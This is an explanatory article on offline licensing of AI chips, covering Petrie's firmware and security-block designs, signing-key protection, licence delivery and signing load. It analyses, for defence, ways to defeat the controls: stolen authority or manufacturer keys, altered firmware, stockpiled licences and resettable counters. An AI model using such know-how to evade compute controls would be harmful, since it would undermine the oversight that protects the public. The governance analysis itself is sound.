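# Licences for AI chips: authorisation keys, licence delivery and what a governance framework must protect

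## How a licence can keep an AI chip running or stop it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Once sold, it works for whoever has it, anywhere, until it breaks. Some researchers and a few politicians propose that an accelerator should need a current licence to run normally. The licence would be a short digital message, signed by an authority, that lets one particular chip do a set amount of work or work for a set time. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner got a new licence. Researchers mostly call this offline licensing, because the chip can check a licence without a live connection to anyone.

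*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares a chip's licence to the product licence that unlocks paid software, except that the chip's licence needs regular renewal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this digital licence from an export licence, which is a government's legal permission to ship a chip abroad. A chip exported with a valid export licence could still stop working if it lacked a digital one.

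The licensing authority decides which chips may run and issues their licences. It could be a regulator, the manufacturer, or several governments acting together. The proposals differ on this, and some leave it open.

### Why license a chip after its sale

Smuggling is the most immediate reason to license chips. The United States restricts sales of its best accelerators to China, but it has little control over a chip once it is abroad. Erich Grunewald, who studies compute governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025). A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, somebody relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company disappears. Licensing would not close this route, but the buyer would get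 a chip whose permission to run would soon expire.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would only require chips to be located, which would not give anyone the power to stop them. One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify an operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

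Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that stolen chips dependent on frequent licences would not work for long.

The most ambitious motive for licensing chips is to be able to halt AI development that turns out to be dangerous. Petrie suggests that if a frontier system showed very dangerous capabilities, regulators could withhold licences generally, and chips would stop working as their existing licences ran out. People who draft international agreements on AI have taken up the idea. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposed agreements and found offline licensing in three and kill switches in four. One proposal has both, so six of the eight have some built-in means of stopping a chip.

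Cutting the electricity is a cruder way to stop a chip. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the reliable last resort for chips gathered in monitored buildings, and see licensing there mainly as a way to need fewer inspectors. Licensing matters most for chips that never reach such a building or have left one unnoticed.

### Why authorisation lapses by itself

Under the proposals, a chip stops unless it has recently received permission to continue. This works like a dead man's switch, the handle that brakes a train when the driver lets go. The alternative is to leave every chip running and send an "off" command to any that should be stopped, but a thief could block that command by disconnecting the chips from the internet. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send a signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding, with no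 internet connection.

If chips need new licences to keep running, a long enough outage at the authority will stop all of them, because a chip can't distinguish a crashed server from a withdrawal of approval. Withdrawing approval also takes time to work, since owners can continue until they have used up the licences they already hold. The authority therefore has to choose between stopping owners quickly and tolerating long outages, however much it issues at once. An authority that issues a month's worth of licences may need a month to stop an owner. With an hour's worth, it can stop an owner within the hour, but an hour-long outage can stop every owner.

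### One licence from request to exhaustion

Suppose a cloud company has a few thousand licensed accelerators and wants one of them to do more work. The details below come from Petrie's two designs, one relying on existing chip features and the other on new circuits.

In the 2025 design, the chip starts a licence request by generating a nonce, a number it uses only once, which the company forwards to the licensing authority. The licence the authority returns is valid only for that nonce, so the company cannot reuse the licence later. The 2024 design can work without a nonce. The company sends in a list of device numbers, by email if necessary, and each new licence carries a higher serial number than the last. The chip records the highest serial number used and rejects any licence numbered at or below it.

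The authority then makes a policy decision about whether to grant the licence. It might want to know who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for. It might also require attestation, a statement signed by the chip that identifies it and the software it is running. Petrie would let chip manufacturers distribute the licences but would rather they didn't decide who gets them, because they might avoid refusing customers for fear of bad publicity.

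If the answer is yes, the authority signs. It has a pair of mathematically linked keys. The authorisation key is secret and can make signatures; the public key, which sits in every chip, can check a signature but cannot make one. Write $m$ for the contents of the licence (which chip, which nonce, how much work), $k$ for the authorisation key and $p$ for the public key. The authority computes

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k, m)$$

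and the chip accepts the licence only if $\mathrm{Verify}(p, m, s)$ comes out true. Change one digit of $m$ and the check fails. Nobody has a practical way to work back from $p$ to $k$, although a large enough quantum computer might do it for the algorithms in common use. This is why taking a chip apart does not help a forger: with this kind of cryptography there is no secret on it to find.

The authority would keep $k$ in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores secret keys and uses them to sign licences without releasing the keys. This protects $k$ from copying, but anyone who gains control of the module can presumably still use it to sign licences.

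Delivery means sending the licence back to the chip. The carrier needs no special trust, because a licence altered in transit fails the check and a copied one will not work on another chip. The carrier can still lose or delay the licence.

The chip now checks the signature, the device number, the nonce or serial number, and whether the amount is sensible (for example, not negative). In the 2024 design, these checks are done by manufacturer-signed firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip from start-up. In the 2025 design, security blocks do them. These are small circuits that each check licences and control one essential function of the chip. If the licence passes, the chip adds the licensed amount to its usage allowance, which is the work it may still do before it needs another licence.

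From then on the allowance counts down, and at zero the chip halts. O'Gara and colleagues, following earlier work at the research organisation RAND, divide any licensing mechanism into the licence, a meter and a "throttling action", which could slow the chip or restrict one capability, such as transfers to memory, instead of halting it completely. Both of Petrie's designs lose any unused allowance when the power goes off. The 2024 chip could then use spare licences stored beforehand. The 2025 chip starts again from zero with a new nonce, so a power cut across a data centre would leave thousands of chips needing fresh licences at once.

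### Time, clock cycles or operations

A licence has to set a limit on some measure of the chip's use. O'Gara and colleagues consider several measures, including energy drawn and data moved to memory, but comparing time, clock cycles and operations shows most of the trade-offs.

A licence that expires on a set date is easy to understand and to write into a regulation. It also prevents an owner from stockpiling licences to outlast a halt, because the saved licences would expire. But the chip then needs a clock that keeps real time and that its owner cannot slow down, and O'Gara and colleagues say that protecting such a clock still needs research.

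Petrie's 2024 design measures licences in clock cycles, the ticks by which a chip times its steps. Petrie chooses them because every AI chip can count them, they track usage time closely, and a chip probably has several clocks that could be compared to detect tampering. The example licence is for $10^{15}$ cycles, which lasts a little under six days at two billion cycles a second and nearly twelve days at half that speed. Because a cycle count carries no date, stockpiling is again a problem. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licences, the authority could ask for attestation that the owner has used the old ones.

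Operations are the individual calculations a chip performs, and they are the closest of these units to what people worry about in AI training. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at $10^{26}$ operations in one training run. A licence measured in operations would be used up only while the chip is calculating. Operations are also harder to meter. A chip has separate circuits for different kinds of arithmetic, and a limit on one kind may miss work done in another. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory traffic and power, according to a RAND analysis cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it would need extra logic to enforce a maximum set by a licence. The counters on today's chips are meant for finding faults and tuning performance, and users can reset them, which would let them exceed the licensed maximum.

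Counting clock cycles seems good enough if the aim is only to switch chips on or off, as Petrie's was in 2024. Limiting how much training someone does would require a measure closer to the number of operations performed.

### Four failures outside the chip

The licensing scheme can fail even when everything on the chip works as designed, because it also depends on a key and a delivery route outside the chip. Petrie's 2025 paper lists three such failures: theft of the authorisation key, destruction of the key, and loss of the channel that carries licences. The scheme can also fail if someone issues a genuine licence to the wrong person.

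Anyone who steals the licensing authority's signing key can sign unlimited licences for any chip that accepts the matching public key. This would benefit smugglers, chip thieves and developers under a halt, and harm the authority and the people its controls are supposed to protect. Honest owners' chips would keep working, so the owners may notice nothing and the theft could stay hidden for a long time. To protect the key, Petrie proposes hardware security modules, strong physical security, separate keys for separate batches of chips, and a quorum, which is a minimum number of key holders who must act together to produce a signature. If firmware checks the licences, the manufacturer's own signing key needs the same protection, because anyone who has it can pass off altered firmware as genuine.

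If someone instead destroys every copy of the authorisation key, nobody can issue another licence, and each chip stops for good once it has used its remaining allowance. This benefits a saboteur who wants the computing power gone, perhaps a hostile state or a rival, but not smugglers. The losses fall on owners who followed the rules and on everyone who relies on their services. Encrypted backups in several distant places guard against this, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. Splitting the key into shares, with a quorum needed to use it, adds the risk that too many members lose their shares and the key becomes unusable.

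A broken delivery channel has the same effect on the chips, but it can be repaired. The key is safe and the authority is willing to issue licences, but requests and licences cannot get through. This again harms owners and benefits anyone who wanted to disrupt them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that central control over chips would attract such attackers. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs, and an out-of-band channel, which is a second route for when the normal network is down. This could be a satellite link or a person carrying a storage device. Some developers already keep sensitive machines off outside networks for security, and they might normally have licences carried in by hand.

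Cryptography cannot detect a wrongly issued licence, because the signature on it is real. Petrie observes in the 2024 paper that smuggled chips would need false applications to the regulator. A shell company whose papers satisfied an exporter could submit the same papers to a licensing authority, or find an insider to approve them. The applicant gains, as does an insider who takes a bribe. The authority and the public lose as they would from a stolen key, but each bad licence does much less harm because it covers one chip for one allowance, and the authority can refuse the next.

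Before a licensing authority can stop a misused chip, it has to find out about the misuse. Random inspections and evidence of the chip's location would help. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Requiring a quorum to approve licences would stop a lone insider, but it adds little if every member relies on the same false application. Given how smugglers already work, deception looks likely to be the most common failure, although a stolen key would do far more damage.

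### Questions for any licensing scheme

The same five questions apply to a proposed design, to a commercial product that already uses licences, and to older systems that depend on a closely guarded key.

- Who holds the key? *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of shared governance for AI agents, equates the holder of the licence-signing key with the governing authority. Such a holder can do harm with no attack at all, by refusing licences to people who ought to have them.
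- What does theft of the key permit? The answer depends on how many chips accept that key and on whether anyone would notice.
- What does loss of the key cause? Chips may stop within hours or within months, and there may or may not be some way to start them again.
- How can the holder replace the key? Revocation, the declaration that nobody should trust a key any longer, has no effect on a chip that never receives the news. Key rollover, the planned replacement of one trusted key by another, needs a way to change the public key in the chip. If firmware contains it, an update could do this, but a smuggler with a stolen key has no reason to install the update. If the key is part of the circuit, nobody can change it after manufacture.
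- How does authorisation reach the device? This covers the normal route, the out-of-band channel if there is one, and how long a chip can run when both are down.

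## Licensing existing accelerators through firmware

A manufacturer cannot add circuits to an accelerator it has already sold, but it can issue new firmware. Petrie's 2024 design puts the licence check in the firmware so that a licensing authority could cover chips already in data centres as well as new ones. O'Gara and colleagues consider mechanisms that work on existing chips especially valuable, because manufacturers are producing more and more accelerators without such controls.

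### Two reports of January 2024

The idea came from CNAS and RAND, which published their reports in the same month. CNAS proposed putting a "security module" on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence. Either the manufacturer or a regulator could renew the licence.

CNAS pointed out that much of the technology was already in wide use. Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But companies rarely design these products to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS therefore suggested proceeding in stages. Manufacturers could start with a simple firmware licence, tied to the terms of the export licence, for chips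 going to countries with a high risk of smuggling. The next chips would show permanent marks if anyone tampered with them, and the ones after that would resist tampering. CNAS thought that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

RAND's working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, looked for security features that might justify exempting advanced chips from American export controls. Under its version of offline licensing, an unlicensed chip would fall back to 1% of its computing performance instead of stopping completely, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The same source says RAND compared the scheme to the feature licences Intel sells for its processors. An hour's work would then take about four days at the reduced speed, and 10,000 unlicensed chips would do at most the work of 100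 licensed ones. That would be close to useless for training a large model, but it would presumably still let an owner test a chip or save unfinished work, which is impossible on a halted chip.

A few months later Petrie worked out the simplest version that a manufacturer could release quickly, and chose a complete halt.

### From start-up to halt

Petrie's licence is a small file with three entries: a number of clock cycles, the number of the chip it is for, and the licence's own serial number. The licensing authority signs all three together. The file does not need to name the owner or the purpose of the work, since the authority has considered those before signing. On a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, Petrie's example licence of $10^{15}$ cycles lasts

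$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.7 \times 10^{9}} \approx 588{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 6.8 \text{ days}.$$

The chip needs three security features, which Petrie considers fairly common. It must reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. It must also reject outdated firmware, because versions released before licensing was introduced are validly signed too. Finally, it needs a small amount of permanent memory that its owner cannot alter. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features, though they do not show how much of this memory is free.

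With those features in place, a licensed chip goes through the following steps:

1. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. It also compares the firmware's version number with a minimum in permanent memory. This minimum is a ratchet, which can go up but never down.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence and checks its chip number, serial number, amount and signature. The public key it needs for the signature is part of the firmware itself.
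3. If there is no such licence, the chip sends an error message asking for one and refuses to compute.
4. If there is one, the chip records the serial number as used and then adds the cycles to its usage allowance. In this order, a power failure between the two actions costs the owner a licence. In the opposite order, it might give the owner one for free.
5. The chip works normally until the allowance runs out, then halts and returns to step 2. An owner who has stored a spare licence should barely notice.

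The meter and the halt are the least finished parts of the design. Petrie proposes that the chip compare several measurements of its own use and discard the remaining allowance if they disagree. The firmware should also compare the meter with the allowance during operations the chip must perform often, so that the comparison is hard to avoid. Petrie says only that protecting the halt depends on how the manufacturer builds it.

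Petrie accepts that someone with physical access to the hardware could defeat the scheme, but hopes that this would take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Rohlf (2024), in a critique of the CNAS and RAND proposals, applies much the same test, under which defeating a hundred chips should cost about a hundred times as much as defeating one. Firmware can fail this test badly because all the chips run the same code, so one flaw may let an attacker defeat them all.

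Such a flaw is also harder to repair than one in ordinary software. The manufacturer can release a corrected version and ask owners to advance the ratchet, which blocks the faulty version, but an owner who wants to evade licensing will not install it. Petrie therefore wants thorough testing before each release, because evaders could keep using a single flawed version indefinitely.

### The manufacturer's key matters as much as the authority's

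The licensing authority's public key is in the chip's firmware, not its circuits. The chip uses this key to recognise the authority's licences, and it accepts the firmware because the manufacturer has signed it. Two secret keys therefore need protection: the authority's authorisation key and the manufacturer's key for signing firmware.

A thief with the authorisation key would have to make a separate licence for each chip, and another each time a chip's allowance ran out. The chips would still run genuine firmware and meter their use. The authority might discover the theft if a chip's attestation showed a serial number higher than any the authority had issued, but a smuggler would be unlikely to share that attestation.

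A thief with the manufacturer's key would not need licences. They could sign altered firmware that leaves out the licence check or replaces the authority's public key with their own, and chips would accept it as genuine. The same firmware could permanently free every chip that accepts the manufacturer's signature from the authority's control. The ratchet would not prevent this, because it only blocks old versions. Attestation might not help either, if the altered firmware contributed to the report. Honest owners would also be at risk, because their chips would accept other malicious firmware signed with the key.

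An attacker can also misuse the manufacturer's key without stealing it. Petrie points out that an employee could put a hidden weakness into the firmware or prepare an altered version. Rohlf expects states to target the source code where engineers write it, as well as the engineers' own devices. If they changed the code unnoticed, the manufacturer would sign the altered firmware itself.

Petrie suggests requiring a quorum of an approved group of regulators, perhaps two-thirds, to sign licences. This would make forgery much harder, but the regulators' public keys would still sit in firmware that one company signs, so an attacker could target that company instead of the regulators.

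Some invented numbers show how little it helps to guard only one key. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1% chance that someone steals the authorisation key and, independently, a 5% chance that someone steals the manufacturer's. The chance of losing at least one is

$$1 - (0.99 \times 0.95) \approx 6\%.$$

Perfect protection for the authorisation key would reduce this only to 5%, whereas halving the risk to the manufacturer's key would reduce it to about 3.5%. The manufacturer's signing process therefore needs precautions at least as strict as the authority's, probably including a quorum of its own.

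Keeping the public key in firmware has one advantage. If the authority lost every copy of its authorisation key, a firmware update with a new public key would let it start issuing licences again. Chips that had already halted could probably recover too, because Petrie's chip loads its firmware before it looks for a licence. If the manufacturer lost its own key, chips would keep accepting licences, but nobody could repair their firmware or replace the authority's public key.

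### One hundred licences in a lifetime

The chip needs somewhere safe to keep a record of the licences it has used. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could change its contents. Signing the record would stop crude changes, but an owner could still restore an older record with a valid signature.

Petrie's preferred solution is to use spare eFuses. Each of these tiny fuses inside the chip stores one bit, and the chip can blow a fuse but never restore it. Manufacturers already use this kind of memory for the firmware ratchet. A counter made of fuses can only go up, and each step uses at least one fuse, so $n$ spare fuses can record at most $n$ licences. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare.

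Take a chip with 100 spare fuses that should work for five years, or about 1,826 days. If it runs continuously and blows one fuse per licence, each licence must last on average

$$\frac{1826}{100} \approx 18 \text{ days}.$$

That is about $2.7 \times 10^{15}$ cycles at 1.7 billion a second. Petrie's example licence would be too small for this chip, which would use up its fuses in 680 days. It would need about 270 fuses to run on licences of that size for five years. If it had only ten fuses, each licence would have to last six months.

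The number of fuses therefore limits how fast the authority can withdraw permission. With 18-day licences, an owner who started a new one just before the authority's decision could keep using the chip for another 18 days. If the decision came at a random moment and the owner had no spare licences, the average delay would be nine days. That might be acceptable for smuggled chips, which would still soon be useless, but it looks slow for a regulator trying to stop a dangerous training run.

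Restarts make the problem worse, since the chip loses its unused allowance whenever the power goes off. A chip that restarts once a month would need two 18-day licences each month, or 120 in five years, but it has only 100 fuses. The authority would have to issue licences that last a full month, or accept that the chip will stop taking licences before the five years are up.

Petrie also describes a design without the record, in which the chip sends a new request with a nonce at each start-up. Licences could then be as short as the authority liked, but the system would be more complex, and the chip could no longer restart on a licence stored in advance.

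### Stockpiling

Suppose an owner keeps a chip switched off for six months but collects an 18-day licence for it every 18 days. The owner then has ten unused licences, all still valid because they have no expiry date. If the authority stopped issuing licences to everybody, this chip could run for half a year after the others had halted. The fuses don't prevent this because they record only the licences a chip has used.

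Petrie's remedy is attestation. The chip would use its own secret key to sign a statement of which licences it had used, and the authority would not let unused licences accumulate. If the authority allowed each chip one spare at a time, an owner could keep running the chip for at most 36 days after a halt, 18 on the current licence and 18 on the spare. Without the spare, the maximum would be 18 days, but the chip would stand idle whenever a new licence arrived late.

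This makes the authority even more dependent on the manufacturer. The authority needs a chip's public key to check its signature, and in Petrie's design the manufacturer keeps the records of these keys. The firmware may also need changing so that attestation covers the use of licences and the position of the ratchet. Petrie rates this kind of attestation as moderately important, below firmware verification and rollback protection. That seems right if the main aim is to make stolen chips useless, but a general halt would be hard to enforce without such attestation.

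### Who decides and who delivers

Petrie sees a conflict of interest in letting manufacturers decide on applications, so owners would apply directly to the licensing authority. The authority would sign the licences it approved and pass them to the manufacturer for distribution. The manufacturer already has the servers, so the authority would not need to build and run a delivery network. The manufacturer would not have the authorisation key, so it could not approve a licence by accident.

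A manufacturer that can sign firmware could deliberately replace the authority's public key or remove the licence check, so the division of labour works only while someone else monitors the firmware. Petrie wants outside auditors and security researchers to examine it, because manufacturers would like to develop it cheaply and disturb their customers as little as possible. Another suggestion is to pay researchers who find flaws and report them privately, at the manufacturer's expense if possible. Governments could also relax export controls on a chip if nobody found a serious flaw in it, which would give its manufacturer a commercial reason to develop the firmware well.

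### The estimates of 2024 and what followed

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that a more robust version would take six. In the best case, new chips and chips already sold could have the firmware within twelve months, and more secure hardware could follow in two to four years. Petrie called the development times rough because manufacturers publish little about how their chips work internally. Petrie thought the firmware would probably be simpler to develop than the limits on cryptocurrency mining Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

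No manufacturer appears to have built the design. In December 2024, CNAS was still asking the US government to fund research on such mechanisms and to reward companies for developing them. O'Gara and colleagues described research on licensing AI hardware as "nascent" in 2025. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed hardware-enforced licensing as technically plausible but without a working prototype. It says the counters on existing chips could be useful in the near term for domestic regulation where cloud companies cooperate, but rates them the weakest option against an owner determined to cheat.

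Incentives may explain the delay more than engineering does. A manufacturer that added licensing on its own would have to sell chips that can stop working against competitors' chips without that risk. Petrie hoped that access to forbidden export markets would make up for this disadvantage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says manufacturers would probably need a legal or treaty mandate.

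Owners of chips already sold would also need a reason to install the update. If governments could not compel them, Petrie suggested requiring the update for easy approval of future chip purchases or for warranty coverage. Either condition might persuade a large cloud company, but the warranty condition would not influence smugglers, because they have no warranty.

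## Thousands of licence checks built into one chip

One flaw in a firmware licence check may let every chip that runs it work without a licence. In September 2025, Petrie proposed building thousands of copies of the check into the circuits of each future chip, in security blocks that work independently of each other.

Petrie wants to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to defeat all or most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

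### What each block does

Each block generates its own nonce, a random 128-bit number. A shared part of the chip, perhaps one of the small control processors already on Nvidia's chips, collects the nonces. The owner sends them to the licensing authority, which signs a separate licence for each block. Each block checks its licence against a public key built into its circuit and keeps its own usage allowance, which falls by one with each operation the block performs.

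The operation can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. Other blocks might do part of the chip's addition. When these blocks stop, data goes to the wrong place or sums are wrong, and the chip's results are useless. The part of the chip that collects nonces needs little protection, because someone who altered it could lose or delay licences but could not forge one.

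Petrie calculates that a new nonce has about a $10^{-25}$ chance of matching one from any earlier licence, assuming a million chips in use for five years. The calculation mistakenly uses 36 trillion earlier licences. Its inputs multiply to 3.65 trillion, so the chance is nearer $10^{-26}$, though both figures are negligible.

### Half a per cent of an H100

The signature check takes up most of a block. Petrie relies on a published circuit of about 9,000 logic gates for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. At four transistors a gate that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use

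$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 0.5\%$$

of them, and roughly the same share of the chip's area. A thousand blocks would use 0.05%.

This leaves only about 4,000 transistors in each block for everything except the signature check. Samar Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the budget "appears tight" once designers add protection against deliberately induced errors and against secrets leaking through power use or timing. Protection against leaks seems less necessary here, since a block that only checks signatures has no secret to leak. The design also has room for larger blocks. If each block needed four times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would still use only 2% of an H100's transistors.

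Fitting the blocks into the chip's layout may be harder than finding room for them, and Petrie accepts that they could complicate layout. The blocks also give an honest owner's chip more ways to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking each year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance of losing at least one in a year. Petrie expects to control such faults with the methods chip designers already use for other components.

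### One key satisfies every block

Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main adversary is a secret project outside any government, with perhaps a billion dollars and considerable hardware expertise. A more ambitious aim is to resist a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Such a state might have helped design or manufacture the chips, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

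Against physical tampering, redundancy can be very powerful. Take an attacker who can defeat any one block without damaging the chip 99% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of defeating all 1,000 blocks would be

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one chip in 23,000. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, because identical blocks share the same design flaws. Petrie therefore suggests putting several kinds of block on each chip, with different layouts and different cryptography. To catch sabotage during design or manufacture, Petrie also wants auditors to examine the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips.

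None of this helps against a stolen authorisation key. The thief can give every block a licence with a valid signature, and every block will accept it. Extra blocks only mean that the thief has to make more signatures, which takes very little effort. The thief doesn't need to touch the circuits, so they don't risk damaging the chip and leave no physical evidence for an inspector to find.

Better protection on the chip therefore makes the signing key a more attractive target. An adversary with a billion dollars might find it much cheaper to bribe an official or break into the authority's computers than to alter thousands of circuits on each of 10,000 chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* names forged licences as a major risk for offline licensing, and the model in *Resourced Authority* has to assume that the signing key is secure.

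Petrie recognises the problem and proposes quorums, hardware security modules and separate keys for separate batches of chips.

### How far the remedies go

A quorum forces a thief to compromise several key holders instead of one. The holders could jointly produce one ordinary signature, which would require no change to the blocks. If they signed separately, each block would have to store several public keys and check several signatures. A quorum protects best when its members use different equipment and staff, because a flaw in software they all ran could expose every member.

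Hardware security modules make the key hard to copy. An intruder who took control of a module could sign licences only while that control lasted, and could not stockpile them for later because each licence must match a nonce that a block has recently generated. But one licence for an enormous amount of work might keep a chip running until its next restart, so the blocks should also reject any licence for more than a fixed amount of work. *Resourced Authority* includes a hardware limit of this kind.

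The authority might have trouble noticing such an intrusion. Licensing 10,000 smuggled chips, each with 1,000 blocks, twice a day would take 20 million signatures a day, only 1% of the normal traffic for a fleet of a million chips. To notice the extra signatures, the authority would have to compare the module's own count of signatures with the number of requests the authority had approved. If the thief had copied the key, this comparison would not reveal the theft, because the thief would be signing outside the module.

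Batch keys limit how many chips one theft can affect. If a million chips share a single key, a thief who steals it can license all of them, but if each batch of 10,000 chips has its own key, one stolen key can license only that batch. Destroying a key likewise affects only one batch.

More keys also give thieves more targets. Imagine that each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year. With one key, there is a 1% chance of losing control of a million chips. With 100 independently guarded keys, the chance of losing at least one is

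$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

although each theft affects only 10,000 chips. The average loss is 10,000 chips a year in both cases. Batch keys therefore exchange a rare catastrophe for frequent smaller losses. That is probably a good exchange when the purpose is to prevent a very large training run, but it depends on keeping the keys apart. If the authority kept all 100 in one vault, a single break-in could expose the whole fleet.

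Someone who steals a batch key can license every chip in that batch for as long as the chips work, and smugglers could look for chips from that batch.

Batch keys are awkward to combine with keys fixed in the circuit, a conflict Petrie does not discuss. Factories print circuits with patterned plates called masks, and every chip made with the same masks has the same hardwired key. A new batch key would require at least one new mask, which is expensive for advanced chips. The factory could instead write a key into each chip after printing it, but Petrie prefers hardwiring because somebody might write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. As a compromise, a manufacturer could hardwire many public keys and permanently select one for each chip, but this would bring back some of that risk.

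### A public key that nobody can replace

A software update cannot change a hardwired public key, so a thief with the manufacturer's firmware key could not replace it. This removes a serious weakness of Petrie's 2024 design. However, in that design, an authority that lost its authorisation key could recover by putting a new public key into the firmware, and Petrie's 2025 paper describes no way to replace a hardwired key.

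Revoking a stolen key would have no effect on the chips, because every block would still accept it. Honest owners might cooperate with other controls, such as inspections, but smugglers would use forged licences until their chips wore out. Only replacing the chips would fully solve the problem.

Destroying every copy of the key would be worse for honest owners, because no firmware could make their chips work again once they had halted. At an assumed price of \$30,000 each, a million halted chips would be \$30 billion of useless equipment. Petrie's encrypted backups in several places would make losing every copy much less likely.

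The key pair also has to exist before the factory makes the masks, since the public half is part of the circuit. If a chip reached customers two years after that and worked for five years, the authority would have to keep the secret half safe for at least seven. Making more chips from the same masks later would lengthen this period.

It might help to give each block a second public key, whose secret half the authority would store offline and use only if it lost the first. An elliptic-curve public key is only 512 bits, so it would take up little space on the chip. Guarding another secret for the life of the chips would be a larger burden. Since the blocks would accept either key, a thief could use whichever was easier to steal.

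This kind of spare key protects against destruction but not theft, because the stolen key still works. The authority could use the spare to sign an order for each block to reject the old key, but a smuggler would not deliver the order to the chip. To limit the damage from theft, the blocks would have to change keys without the owner's cooperation.

One of Petrie's alternative blocks might be able to change its public key over time, because it keeps a permanent count of the licences it has used. It builds each nonce from that count and the block's identity number instead of using random numbers. Petrie estimates that 2,000 one-way memory bits would be enough for daily licences over five years. Such a block could use its first public key for 400 licences, its second for the next 400, and so on through five keys. If each licence had a maximum size, a thief with the current key could use it only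 until the block switched to the next one.

Nobody appears to have worked out this kind of automatic key rollover in detail. If the authority lost any of the later keys, every chip would stop permanently when that key was due to take over. The authority would also have to create and guard all five keys before the first chip left the factory.

Using different keys for different blocks on the same chip would extend redundancy to the keys. One organisation might license half the blocks and another the rest. A thief would then need both keys, because a chip with half its blocks stopped is useless. Petrie's plan to mix several signature algorithms on one chip could have this effect, provided different people guarded the keys. But losing either key would stop the chip.

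### Two billion signatures a day

Petrie's estimate of how many licences the system would issue also shows how hard the authority's key would have to work. It assumes 1,000 blocks on each chip, a million chips, and two licences per block per day:

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 2 = 2 \text{ billion signatures a day}.$$

A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 23,000 signatures a second, day and night. The number depends heavily on the design:

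| Design for one million chips | Signatures a day | Signatures a second |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 blocks, two licences a day | 2 billion | 23,000 |
| 10,000 blocks, two licences a day | 20 billion | 230,000 |
| 1,000 blocks, one licence every five days | 200 million | 2,300 |
| One signature for all the blocks on a chip, twice a day | 2 million | 23 |

Petrie recommends hardware security modules but does not discuss their speed. Commercial models make anywhere from hundreds of elliptic-curve signatures a second to more than ten thousand. The authority would need 24 modules that each made 1,000 signatures a second, or three that each made 10,000, plus spares. It would need about ten times as many for chips with 10,000 blocks. A body that controls a million accelerators could afford this, but every module would need the key or a share of it, and all of them would have to sign continuously and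 automatically.

Organisations usually store their most valuable keys offline and use them only at a ceremony, where several people meet in a secure room, check each other's identity and watch each signature. During a one-hour ceremony, the blocks in Petrie's example would request 83 million licences. Nobody could check them individually, and chips that had just restarted would have to wait for the next ceremony.

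A quorum does not remove this conflict. If each licence needed three separate signatures, the members together would have to sign 6 billion times a day. Each member would need fast, automatic equipment connected in some way to incoming requests. If that equipment approved whatever the other members had approved, the quorum would provide little independent judgement.

The authority could reduce the load to 23 signatures a second by signing once for a whole chip. That is easy for a machine but still far too many for people. The authority would condense the chip's 1,000 nonces into one short code and sign that. Each block would receive the signature and about ten other codes, which it would use to confirm that its own nonce was included. Petrie's paper does not include this method, which would add some circuitry to every block.

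The same method could combine requests from the entire fleet into one signature twice a day, which would make a ceremony possible. But the people present would be approving a computer-prepared list of a million chips, so an attacker who could add chips to the list would not need to steal the key. The authority could also use a ceremony to authorise a temporary key for its machines, as happens with the internet's root key. The blocks would then have to check the temporary key's credentials as well as the licence.

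Petrie's calculation uses two licences a day, although the paper also advises issuing licences that last for days, which would reduce the signing load.

Owners may also object to the traffic. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per request. Nonces look random, so an owner could not easily tell whether a dishonest manufacturer had hidden stolen data among them. That risk would worry companies that disconnect their data centres from outside networks to protect their models.

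### Blocks that share a secret with the authority

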